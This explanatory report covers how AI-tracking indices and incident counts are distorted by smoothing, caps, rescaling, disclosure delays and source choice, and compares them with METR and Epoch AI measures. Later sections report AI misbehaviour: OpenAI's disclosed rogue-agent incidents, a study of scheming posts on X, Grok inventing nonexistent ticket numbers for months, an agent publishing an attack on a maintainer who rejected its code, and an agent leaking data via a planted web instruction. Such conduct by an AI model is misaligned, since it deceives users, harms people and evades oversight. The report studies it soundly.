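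Software then matched the topics to categories in an MIT risk list by comparing their wording. No topic matched the category for AI system failures. The "misinformation" series came entirely from one topic and peaked with news about AI regulation, such as the EU's AI Act. The series still passed a demanding test of prediction. Shares that tended to rise with it earned about 0.5% a month more than shares that tended to fall with it, after adjustment for standard risk factors, and a related estimate was significant in all 30 versions of the test. Shen concludes that the series probably reflects how clear AI policy is. The test showed that the series contained information, but the "misinformation" label was misleading.

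### What an AI tracker could borrow

An audit can be useful with far fewer than 12,000 articles. For *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (Landowska, Kłopotek and Zhang, 2026), three people read 600 articles without knowing which had matched the keywords. The sample had 480 matching articles and 120 near misses, which contained economy and uncertainty words but no policy word. The readers judged 70.2% of the matching articles relevant, along with 34 of the near misses. Two people separately coded 120 of the 600 articles and agreed on 87.5% of them.

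Near misses are the part of this design that AI trackers most need. Suppose AIM keeps 30 real cases out of 1,000 AI events a day, and 1% of the 970 it rejects are also real. It would miss about ten a day, a quarter of all real cases, but a random sample of 120 rejected events would contain only about one of them. The OECD could find more by sampling events that passed AIM's filter on summaries but were later dropped because none of their articles qualified.

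The Polish team also had to account for newspapers added to the index in 2009, 2011 and 2014. In the two papers available throughout, the index jumped by 71.6 points in the 2008–09 financial crisis. When Landowska and colleagues linked the panels by adding a constant, following Baker and colleagues, the jump shrank to 45.1 points and three months had impossible negative values. Multiplying by a ratio instead gave a jump of 67.2 points and no negative values. A tracker that adds sources could link its old and new series both ways and publish the difference.

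Splitting outlets by political leaning would also work as a check on AI incident counts. Allaham and colleagues found that right- and left-biased American outlets emphasize different AI harms. If the two groups' incident counts rose at different rates, the trend would partly depend on which outlets the tracker includes.

To copy the stock market test, a tracker could run its software on a subject with official records. For instance, the OECD could run AIM's method on workplace injuries and compare the result with government figures. Airline crashes would be too easy a test, because journalists report nearly all of them. A major product launch could serve as the equivalent of the shutdown test, because it produces a great deal of AI news in its first few days, before many people have used the product. If a tracker's count of incidents jumps in those days, media attention is the likely reason.

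For self-driving cars, a researcher could also forecast each month's collisions in California from earlier official reports alone, then add the AIID's count and see whether the forecast errors shrink. The AIID's weak correlation with those reports suggests that the improvement would be small.

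## What smoothing, caps and rescaling do to a trend

Most trackers process their counts before publishing them. They may average several months together, limit how much one day or subject can add, or combine several counts into one score. The effect of press attention on a count is hard to estimate, but anyone who knows a tracker's formula can calculate exactly how the processing changes a trend.

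### How late a moving average runs

Smoothing replaces each value in a series with an average of values near it in time. A common version is the trailing 12-month mean, which averages the current month with the 11 before it.

Suppose incidents double every four months. Each month's count is then 0.841 times the next month's (2 to the power −1/4), so the 12-month mean, as a fraction of the current month's count, is

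(1 + 0.841 + 0.841² + … + 0.841¹¹) / 12 = 0.46

The smoothed value is 46% of the current count. The count passed that level 4 × log₂(1 / 0.46) months ago, so the smoothed line lags by about 4.5 months. A three-month mean would be 85% of the current count and lag by about one month.

While the pace stays the same, the smoothed line still shows the right growth rate, because it also doubles every four months. It misleads when the pace changes. Here the count doubles every four months until it reaches 800 in December, then stays there:

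| | December | March | June | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly count | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Trailing 12-month mean | 367 | 531 | 671 | 770 | 800 |

The line more than doubles over 11 months in which nothing grew.

A centered average, which uses months on both sides, avoids the delay. But on the same doubling series, a 13-month centered average is about 22% too high, and it cannot be calculated for the latest six months. Chart makers who fill that gap with a shorter window have to revise those points later.

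AIM's monthly incident counts show the difference smoothing makes. AI News, an industry news site, reported that they peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month moving average of 326. If that average covers January and the five months before it, those five months averaged about 304, and January was 43% higher. When incidents occur independently, chance typically moves a count by about its square root, here 17, so a jump of 131 is far too large to be chance alone. A reader who saw only the 326 would have missed most of the jump. The two figures would also fit steady growth that doubled the count every five and a half months, and only the separate monthly values could distinguish that from a sudden jump.

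### Exponential smoothing

Some series use a formula with no fixed window:

new smoothed value = a × newest count + (1 − a) × previous smoothed value

Here a is a number between 0 and 1. The newest count has a weight of a, the count before it a(1 − a), the one before that a(1 − a)², and so on. Multiplying each weight by the age of its count and adding up the results gives the average age of the information in the line:

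mean lag = (1 − a) / a

With a = 0.5 the mean lag is one month, and with a = 0.2 it is four months. A series that rises by the same number every month lags by exactly this mean. A series that doubles every four months lags by only 2.8 months when a = 0.2, because its recent counts are much larger than its old ones.

If a burst of coverage adds 120 records in one month, a 12-month mean rises by 10, stays up for a year, and then falls by 10 when the burst leaves the window, even if nothing else changes. Exponential smoothing with a = 0.2 rises by 24 at once, and that increase shrinks by a fifth each month.

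### Trends made of noise

Smoothing can also create patterns where there are none. Suppose someone rolls a die 12 times and gets 2, 5, 1, 6, 6, 4, 5, 1, 2, 1, 3 and 6. The averages of every three consecutive rolls are 2.7, 4.0, 4.3, 5.3, 5.0, 3.3, 2.7, 1.3, 2.0 and 3.3. On a chart they look like a boom, a slump and the start of a recovery.

This happens because neighboring averages share most of their data. Two neighboring averages over w periods have w − 1 values in common, so for pure noise the correlation between them is

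(w − 1) / w = 1 − 1/w

Consecutive points share 67% of their months in a three-month moving average and 92% in a 12-month one. Each point on a 12-month line will therefore sit close to the one before it, whatever the data are.

The overlap also makes a short series look longer than it is. Two years of monthly data produce 13 trailing 12-month means, but only the first and last have no months in common. An analyst who fits a trend to the 13 points as if they were independent observations will be far too confident in it. Even the direction of the latest change is less informative than it looks, because it depends only on whether this month's count is higher or lower than the count from the same month a year ago.

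### When averaging is worth it

Without averaging, noise can hide the trend. *Measuring economic uncertainty using news-media textual data* (Eckley, 2016) works out how much noise to expect in a newspaper series, using the share of *Financial Times* articles that contain "uncertain", "uncertainty" or "uncertainties".

Eckley treats each article as an independent draw with the same chance of containing one of the words. The newspaper prints about 200 articles a day, and about 4.4% contain one. That makes 8.7 articles on an average day, and chance alone would typically move the number by about 2.9. Subtracting this noise from the total variation in the series leaves the signal, meaning real changes in how often journalists express uncertainty:

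| Period | Articles per period | Noise variance ÷ signal variance | Noise as a share of all variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 200 | 0.871 | 47% |
| Week | 1,200 | 0.205 | 17% |
| Month | 5,200 | 0.054 | 5% |
| Quarter | 15,600 | 0.020 | 2% |
| Year | 64,200 | 0.006 | 0.6% |

(The last column follows from the ratios. The same table also has a row for the standard deviation of the signal, and it is wrong, since it makes the daily signal vary more than the signal and noise together. Eckley seems to have multiplied where the formula divides. The ratios are unaffected.)

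A daily series therefore needs averaging, while a monthly one at this volume hardly does. As Eckley acknowledges, the true noise may be larger than these figures because the mix of topics in the newspaper also varies by chance and journalists influence each other.

How much averaging an AI tracker needs depends on how many records it has. AIM adds more than 600 a month, so chance moves its monthly total by about 4%, and a 12-month mean would add months of delay for little benefit. The AIID listed 362 incidents for 2025, according to AI News, or about 30 a month. At that rate, monthly counts from 19 to 41 would be normal even if nothing had changed. A single category in either tracker may have only one or two records a month, in which case yearly totals are about the finest detail worth reading. Non-overlapping yearly totals also avoid the false smoothness of a moving average.

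To get a monthly share, Eckley divides the month's matching articles by all the month's articles. Averaging the daily shares instead would give quiet days as much weight as busy ones. If 2 of 20 AI events are incidents on a quiet Sunday and 6 of 200 are on Monday, the average of the two daily shares is 6.5%, but incidents make up only 3.6% of the events over both days.

### Five kinds of cap

A cap is an upper limit on a count, component or score. Some caps are deliberate and some come from limited staff or software, but all of them flatten growth.

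**A limit on items per day or month** can hide changes in the number of reports. The AIID has no stated limit, but its editors' time acts as one. A team that can process 40 reports a month and receives 30, 60, 120, 20 and 20 over five months would publish 30, 40, 40, 40 and 40 records, because it would spend the last two months working through the backlog. The line would stay flat from the second month while reports doubled and then fell to 20. If the team skipped the extra reports instead of saving them, the line would depend on which ones it preferred. The AI Incident Database (2026) warns against reading clusters in its new records as measures of how often harm occurs.

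**One record per pair of actors per day.** As with the merged robotaxi crashes earlier, a tracker that allows a company and a regulator, say, only one record a day is counting days with at least one event. If events fall at random through a 30-day month, the expected numbers are:

| True events in the month | 15 | 30 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 12 | 19 | 26 | 29 | 30 |

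The number of events grows 16-fold and the number of records about 2.5-fold. Someone who knows the rule can partly reverse it:

true events = −30 × ln(1 − records / 30)

This turns 26 records back into 60 events. But 28 records give an estimate of 81 events, 29 give 102, and 30 give no finite estimate, so near the cap one day without a record changes the result a lot.

**A ceiling on one component.** Suppose a tracker gives 5 points for each confirmed corporate rollout of AI, up to 100, and this component makes up 20% of a total score. The other components stay at 40. If rollouts double every four months:

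| Month | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Component (maximum 100) | 25 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total score (maximum 100) | 37 | 42 | 52 | 52 | 52 |

The total stays flat after month 8, although rollouts quadruple. If each doubling added 20 points, the component would keep rising until month 16 and then go flat too.

A scale with a fixed end has to move in smaller and smaller steps as it nears that end, or stop, or go back, whatever happens to the danger it measures. The Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses to express the danger of global catastrophe, began in 1947 at seven minutes to midnight. In 2026 it moved forward four seconds, to 85 seconds to midnight, according to ITWeb, a South African technology news site. A four-second move would have been a 1% change in 1947. Moves near the end are hard to compare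 with moves near the start unless the makers publish a rule for the size of the steps.

AIM has no bulk download, and its website exports at most 100 results at a time, which affects researchers more than readers of the chart. Mengesha and colleagues got around this by downloading short date ranges and joining the files. Copying the whole database, which held about 17,629 records in mid-September 2026 by the OECD's count, would take at least 177 downloads. At more than 20 records a day, even a five-day range exceeds the limit. A researcher who exported one file per month without noticing the limit would find exactly 100 records in every recent month and might conclude that AI incidents had leveled off.

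### Rescaling

Some changes of scale are harmless. Setting the average of a base period to 100, as the makers of the newspaper uncertainty index do, changes the units and leaves all the ratios alone. Fitting a series between its own lowest and highest values does not:

score = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest) × 100

Suppose a chart is rescaled so that its lowest month is 0 and its highest is 100. Monthly counts of 300, 310 and 320 become 0, 50 and 100, so growth of 7% fills the whole chart. If the fourth month's count is 400, the first three scores become 0, 10 and 20. The third month's score falls from 100 to 20 although its count has not changed, and a reader who saved the old chart will find that it disagrees with the new one.

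Dividing by news volume is also rescaling. Eckley argues that articles about uncertainty in a subject should be divided by all articles on that subject, because other divisors add noise and slow trends unrelated to uncertainty. The choice of divisor mattered most when comparing years far apart. News volume about AI has grown so much that almost any comparison with the years before ChatGPT is similarly sensitive to that choice.

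### Pace AI's weekly score

Pace AI, a small independent site, publishes a weekly score from 0 to 10 for how much happened in AI and work. According to its *Methodology* (2026), a language model tags news stories by type, strength of evidence and scale, and fixed rules turn the tags into five component scores. The weights are 30% for labor, 20% each for deployment and capability, and 15% each for regulation and markets. The site then divides the weighted total by 10. If a component has no data in some week, the site splits its weight among the others in proportion to their own weights.

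Here are two invented weeks, with component scores out of 100. The third row repeats the first week without its regulation score:

| | Labor | Deployment | Capability | Regulation | Markets | Pace AI's weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week one | 80 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 4.75 | 4.2 |
| Week two | 30 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 4.65 | 4.8 |
| Week one, regulation missing | 80 | 40 | 40 | none | 40 | 5.4 | 5.0 |

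With all five components, week one's weighted total is 24 + 8 + 8 + 1.5 + 6 = 47.5, or 4.75. If the software finds nothing on regulation and that component's weight is shared among the other four, the total is 46 / 0.85 = 54.1, or 5.4. The score rises by about 0.65 because sharing out the weight amounts to assuming that regulation scored 54, the weighted average of the other components, when a quiet week for lawmaking would have scored close to 10.

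The right treatment depends on why the data are missing. If a news feed failed, redistributing the weight is a reasonable guess. If no government did anything that week, the score should be zero, and the total would be 4.6. It is unclear from Pace AI's description which of these counts as "no data". A reader could mistake a run of missing weeks for a burst of activity.

The weights matter as much, because they can change even the direction of the trend. From week one to week two, the score falls slightly under Pace AI's weights but rises under equal weights. Pace AI gives labor the most weight because working people care about it most. That is a sensible reason for a newsletter, but it is unrelated to how large or certain the changes are. Publishing the five components separately would let readers apply their own weights.

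Pace AI also sorts the scores into four zones, from "Walking" to "Sprinting". It set the boundaries using a year of past data so that Walking would be common and Sprinting rare, and says they need adjusting if every week is "Running". This keeps the labels useful for comparing one week with its neighbors. But if AI's effects on work sped up permanently, the adjustment would eventually relabel the faster pace as ordinary, and the zones would no longer show the acceleration. The numerical scores should be less affected by such a change, since Pace AI does not revise old ones, but this also means that every change in the rules creates a series break.

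### IMD's AI Safety Clock

Readers can recalculate Pace AI's total from its components, but they can't do the same for the AI Safety Clock from the Swiss business school IMD. The clock uses minutes to midnight to express the risk of "uncontrolled" artificial general intelligence, meaning highly capable AI that acts without human oversight and could cause serious harm. When IMD (2024) launched the clock, it described a private dashboard that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. IMD's experts combine this information with their own judgment of how sophisticated and autonomous AI is and how well it can act on the physical world.

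IMD (2025) lists the first four readings, and IMD (2026) announced the fifth:

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Move | Minutes moved per month since the last reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | | |
| December 2024 | 26 | 3 | about 1 |
| February 2025 | 24 | 2 | about 1 |
| September 2025 | 20 | 4 | about 0.6 |
| March 2026 | 18 | 2 | about 0.3 |

The latest available reading is still 18, which IMD's *AI Safety Clock* page showed in early September 2026.

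The clock's September 2025 move was its largest single step, and IMD called it the biggest leap yet. But the step covered almost seven months, so the clock was moving more slowly than before. By March 2026 its speed had fallen to about a third of what it was at the start, while IMD described progress as relentless. The risk may have grown more slowly, a minute may represent more risk as midnight approaches, or the experts may be rationing the remaining minutes, since at the original speed the clock would reach midnight in 18 months. IMD publishes no scores for the three dimensions, no weights and no rule for converting them into minutes, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right.

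Readers can confirm that the events IMD cites took place, and when. For example, four major AI models came out in 25 days, by IMD's dates of 17 November to 11 December 2025. Readers can also check whether IMD cited the same development more than once. In September 2025 IMD wrote that AI agents had "crossed from experimentation to mainstream deployment", and in March 2026 it used the same words for the defining shift of the six months since. The March text also mentions President Trump's revocation of AI safety orders on his first day in office, in January 2025, and IMD had already given US deregulation as a reason for the February 2025 move. Without a published rule, readers cannot know whether either development counted twice or was only background.

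IMD defends using judgment by citing research that combining independent assessments from people with different expertise improves accuracy. That is a good argument for a panel, but the benefit depends on the experts working independently, and IMD does not publish their individual ratings. Knowing that the last reading was 20 also makes it easier to propose 18 than 12 or 25. IMD could test for this effect by giving a second panel the same evidence without the previous reading and publishing both results.

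*The AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), from the website INHUMAIN.AI, stood at eight minutes to midnight in February 2026, when IMD's clock stood at 20. The two clocks define midnight differently, so their readings do not contradict each other, and matching readings would not have confirmed either clock.

In March 2026 IMD made part of its judgment easier to test by naming signals that would probably decide the clock's next move, including agent systems that run continuously across organizations with minimal oversight, and leading models that plan over the long term or coordinate with other AI systems. The next update could go through these signals one by one. If the clock moves because of something not on the list, readers will learn that the decision did not depend only on the list.

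### What a tracker should publish

A reader can undo most processing if the tracker publishes a few extra numbers:

| Processing | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Moving average | the unsmoothed count for each period, and the length of the window |
| Exponential smoothing | the unsmoothed counts, and the value of a |
| Limit on items, or one record per day | how many items the limit removed in each period |
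| Ceiling on a component | the component's value before the ceiling |
| Weighted total | every component's score, the weights, and a mark for missing data with the reason |
| Rescaling | the original values, and the lowest, highest or base value used |
| Expert judgment | each expert's rating from before any discussion, and the rule for combining them |

The unsmoothed counts matter most because recovering them from a chart works badly. Exponential smoothing can be reversed with two neighboring values:

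newest count = (new smoothed value − (1 − a) × previous smoothed value) / a

If a = 0.2 and the smoothed line goes from 50 to 54, the newest count was (54 − 40) / 0.2 = 70. But if the tracker rounds its smoothed values to whole numbers, the count could be anywhere from about 65.5 to 74.5. Reversing a 12-month mean also requires the count from a year earlier, and rounding can make each result wrong by as much as 12.

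Trackers should also keep dated copies of the whole series. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which charts AIID data, warns that the numbers keep changing, including those for past years. Without a dated copy, nobody can tell whether a rise between two versions came from new incidents or from old ones that editors had just found. Pace AI never changes an old score, which preserves what readers saw at the time but leaves no continuous series. It already checks each new set of rules against all its past data, and publishing those recalculated scores beside the originals would give readers a continuous series too.

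## News counts beside direct measures of AI development

Even a tracker that publishes its raw counts and formulas measures only news reports, so it can reflect a change in AI only if the change comes with a public act that a journalist can date. For example, it can count a parliament's vote on a law, but not a million more people starting to ask chatbots for medical advice, because nobody announces when that happens.

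| Part of AI development | Dated public act | What can change without one | Direct measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | release of a model | how difficult a task the model can do | tests on a fixed set of tasks |
| Computing power | announcement or opening of a data center | how many chips are running | satellite images, chip sales |
| Spending | announced investment | how much money a company pays out | capital spending in company accounts |
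| Adoption | product launch, company rollout | how many people use AI, and how often | usage logs, repeated surveys |
| Incidents | accident, lawsuit, company disclosure | harm that nobody notices or reports | mandatory reports, such as those on self-driving collisions |
| Law | vote, signature, court ruling | how strictly officials enforce the rules | official texts, enforcement records |

News counts are best suited to measuring changes in law, because passing a law is both a public event and the change being measured. Even so, one law can produce separate stories when a government proposes it, passes it and brings it into force, and a count gives a one-page rule on chatbot labels the same weight as the EU's AI Act. News counts are least suited to measuring adoption, because companies announce that they are giving staff an AI assistant, but few announce that staff have stopped using it.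 A survey repeated every quarter with the same question would detect both the start and the end of use.

### Capability

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, expresses capability as a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It estimates this by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and testing models on them. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In a November 2026 update, METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

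Headline counts can't yield that rate because they don't measure the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A news tracker would record two releases, as it would for any other pair of models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR, where Cotra works, estimated a time horizon of about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Newspapers also have limited space, and to match eightfold yearly growth they would have to print 64 times as many AI stories after two years.

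A tracker could instead extract METR's numbers from news articles, but then METR would be doing the measuring, and every retelling could add errors. The four-month figure, for example, comes from Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article about METR's work, and the only sources the summary lists are two earlier Newsroom America summaries of the same article. Cotra puts the pace from 2019 through 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year, or more than six months each. The four-month figure may describe only the latest part of the chart. Software that took an older figure from Cotra and a newer one from Newsroom America would report a sharp acceleration, even though both describe METR's earlier measurements.

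METR's own measurements are also becoming less certain. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' (2026) *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* ends "and are getting harder to measure". The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Soon afterward Opus 4.6 came close to exhausting the larger set. The 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at one doubling every four months. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

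The January enlargement was also a series break. METR's estimates for earlier models shifted, mainly because the tasks had changed and partly because of random variation between runs. METR could run earlier models on the new tasks and compare the results. News trackers can rarely reconstruct their earlier data in this way.

For its November update METR added tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones.

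Time horizons are measured in hours, so people can also check forecasts of them in a way they couldn't check a forecast of "more AI headlines." In January, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought that forecast was much too low.

Two reanalyses give some idea of how far to trust the doubling time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the time a person needs. For tasks of about two to 30 minutes, length hardly affects how hard the task is for an AI. A model's horizon can therefore jump from three minutes to 30 with little improvement, while the next tenfold rise, from 30 minutes to five hours, takes much more. As a result,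 growth when horizons were a few minutes long overstates progress. Outside the two-to-30-minute range, the relationship between length and difficulty is close to a straight line, so recent doublings are easier to compare.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines errors in the human task times. METR averages the times of successful attempts and treats the result as exact, although some tasks had few attempts and some had no successes. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case because, as with incident counts, an error that multiplies every value by the same number does not affect the growth rate.

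An error that grows with task length would not cancel out of the doubling time. Suppose METR's fastest programmers worked only on the longest tasks, and their times made 16-hour tasks look like 12-hour ones. If the best models went from a one-hour to a 16-hour horizon in 16 months, they would appear to have reached only 12 hours, and the doubling time would be measured as 4.5 months instead of four. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the data.

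METR's doubling time also applies mainly to tasks whose answers software can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Two grades a year apart show progress but are not enough to calculate a growth rate, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

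### Computing power

Companies announce data centers long before they fill them with chips, and some never publish how many chips they have installed. The research group Epoch AI estimates the number from outside. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, describe how it did this for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia:

1. Epoch AI bought high-resolution satellite images of the site's three zones. It set aside the north zone because those buildings had far fewer cooling towers, and AI chips produce a lot of heat.
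2. It estimated how much heat the cooling units on the four remaining buildings could remove, using their type, size and number. This implied that the computers inside could draw 286 megawatts.
3. It looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image showed what appeared to be vapor above a cooling tower, and another showed colored "ghosts" that suggested moving fans. Epoch AI concluded that three of the four were running.
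4. It assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling four months before the building opened. That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips.
5. It converted these into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, counting each 910C as 0.76 of an H100.

Horinger's estimated capacity is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee. If the figure for Colossus 2 were exact, the interval would put Horinger at between 3% and 12% of its capacity. The top of that range is above the one-tenth that Cottier and Bye treat as a ceiling, but Horinger would still have far less capacity than Colossus 2.

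Most of the uncertainty probably comes from the fourth step, because it depends on a separate estimate of Huawei's sales and on the assumption that the racks are full. Cottier and Bye check the result against total supply and find that, by August, Horinger would have used 11% of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold, which they consider plausible.

A news count could record Huawei's announcements about the site and the date of any opening ceremony. It would probably miss the fourth building starting up, which Epoch AI expects by December 2026, and it would count a small site the same as a huge one.

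### Money promised and money spent

Adding up the amounts in investment announcements can overstate investment, because several announcements may cover the same money and the spending may take years. In a hypothetical case, a company announces a $40 billion data center plan in January, to run over eight years. In May its chip supplier announces a $15 billion order, part of the same $40 billion. In September the company raises the plan to $50 billion. A tracker that adds up the headlines gets $105 billion for the year, while the plan is worth $50 billion and the company has spent $2 billion.

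The next year the company announces nothing and spends $8 billion. The tracker's figure falls from $105 billion to zero, although spending has quadrupled.

Company accounts list capital spending for each quarter, but they appear weeks after the quarter ends, private companies may not publish them, and a retailer's total can mix AI data centers with warehouses. They work best alongside news announcements, which are an early sign of what a company intends to spend, while the accounts record what it actually spent.

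### Incidents that surface late

AI companies know about some incidents long before the public does, but they discover others late. OpenAI disclosed six cases of misbehaving AI models in September 2026 and four more in October. It rated two of the October cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

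An invented example, with 19 cases at one company, shows what such delays do to a trend:

| | May | June | July | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases by date of event | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cases by date of publication | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

A chart by publication date would suggest that the agents began misbehaving in July and got worse until September. A chart by event date would show steady improvement since May. The second chart is more accurate for spring but may be just as wrong for autumn, because the company may not yet have found the September cases.

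Epidemiologists correct for such delays by using the length of past delays. If half of earlier cases came to light within three months, then two known cases from three months ago suggest about four in total. This works only if delays stay steady, and OpenAI has just changed its procedure. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, described September's six cases as the first under a new disclosure framework, and Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported a new internal process for raising safety issues. If cases now come out sooner, a correction based on the old delays would be too large.

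The new framework probably made OpenAI's incidents more likely to be reported, so a rise in reported incidents after September 2026 could come from the framework alone. It also makes comparisons between companies unfair, because a company that publishes its agents' failures will look worse in a tracker than one that keeps them private.

Trackers could also count the September disclosure in different ways. ABC News, in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026), and the other outlets reported it as one piece of news, so AIM's software might well group the articles into a single event. The AIID's editors could open six incident IDs, one for each case. They could also open none, because the AIID requires harm or a near miss, and the cases arose during training and evaluation and involved unreleased models, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out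 Formal Reporting Framework*.

Governments can also learn of incidents late. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Australia's government did not hear until September about the June breach of its health department website. AIM dates its entry to November, so a monthly chart could place the breach in June, September or November.

### What laboratories hold back

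A model that a laboratory keeps private has no launch, reviews or user complaints for a news tracker to count. METR's public series has a similar gap because it covers only publicly available models, and METR warns readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models. As of May 2026, three released models (Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) also had no published time horizon.

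METR sometimes gets access to a laboratory's internal information. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers cannot check those conclusions from the public text. A count of news stories about the assessment would contain even less of the evidence.

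Publication dates can reverse the order in which evaluators reached their views. METR wrote its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026, before the model's release. It then had access to much more internal information for the Anthropic assessment, which it published on 5 November. METR (2026) published the September observations on 9 November and referred readers to the assessment for its broader understanding. A tracker sorted by publication date would list the September observations as the newer view, although they were written earlier and rested on less evidence.

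News reports of AI incidents often leave out the cause. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that public reports omit what an investigator most needs, such as an agent's written reasoning or its browser history. If an agent emails a customer's private data to a stranger, a journalist can report the leak, but only the activity log would show whether a malicious web page had planted the instruction, the developer had failed to filter such text, or the agent had misread its task. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of an agent's tools, and to give them to investigators on request. Without that information, a tracker can classify agent incidents by their result but seldom by their cause.

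### Collecting incidents from social media

Users see many AI failures that journalists never hear about. Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for AI scheming in public posts, partly because news-based databases favor stories that are novel, emotional or deadly. Scheming incidents tend to be technical, so those databases probably miss many of them. The researchers searched X because many people who use AI professionally post there, and because users had reported earlier incidents there first.

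Their search looked for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word describing scheming or expressing shock, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. It found 3,391,950 posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. An inexpensive language model, told to keep borderline posts, cut these to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming. Of these, 895 scored 5 or more, and they described 698 separate incidents.

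The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, or a doubling about every seven and a half weeks. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this with two measures of general discussion:

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first filter | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
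| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

Incidents per filtered post nearly tripled, so growth in general discussion cannot explain the whole rise. The comparison is less useful for ruling out better evidence as a cause. More than 99% of the filtered posts scored below five, so their number mostly depends on how many jokes, complaints and vague suspicions people post. If users of coding agents learned to attach fuller logs, more posts would reach five even if the agents behaved as before. The researchers acknowledge that greater attention and more reporting of high-quality evidence could account for the increase. More use of agents could too, and the researchers had no count of how many sessions people ran.

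Errors by the scoring model are less likely to have created the trend. If it wrongly gave a score of five or more to 0.1% of the unsuitable posts, it would have added about 180 false reports, a fifth of the 895. But at a constant error rate, false reports would have grown 1.7 times, in line with the number of filtered posts, which would make the true growth look smaller. The error rate could still have risen if the kind of post changed, and the team's accuracy test was too small to detect this because it used only 52 posts. On those, Opus 4.6 agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other (weighted kappa of 0.77 against 0.70). The researchers picked it as the best of nine models on the same posts, so its score is probably a little too high.

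The total depends heavily on the cutoff. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly five, so a cutoff of six would have left 182. Calculating growth for those 182 alone would show whether the trend holds for higher-scoring incidents.

The sample also has problems that no cutoff can fix. People who post about AI on X are disproportionately technical workers and people interested in AI safety, so an agent that misleads a hospital clerk is less likely to appear in the data. Screenshots are easier to fake than links to shared chatbot conversations. Most important, a user has to notice the deception before posting about it. The chatbot Grok told one user for months about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist, and admitted this only when the user confronted it. Successful scheming would never enter the data, so a rise in posts could mean that agents scheme more or that users have become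 better at catching them.

The collection can still show that certain behaviors happen outside the laboratory. In the highest-scoring case, an AI agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code for matplotlib, a widely used programming library. The volunteer confirmed the story on his own blog. One such case proves that the behavior occurs, but even hundreds cannot show how often.

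### Where news does better

News is most useful for establishing what happened in public and when. Reporters usually cover a model's release, a court ruling or a new law the day it happens, while METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model and never tests some models. METR's chart plots each model's time horizon against its release date, so a good list of releases supplies the data for one of the two axes. Readers could also use the list to see which models METR has not yet tested.

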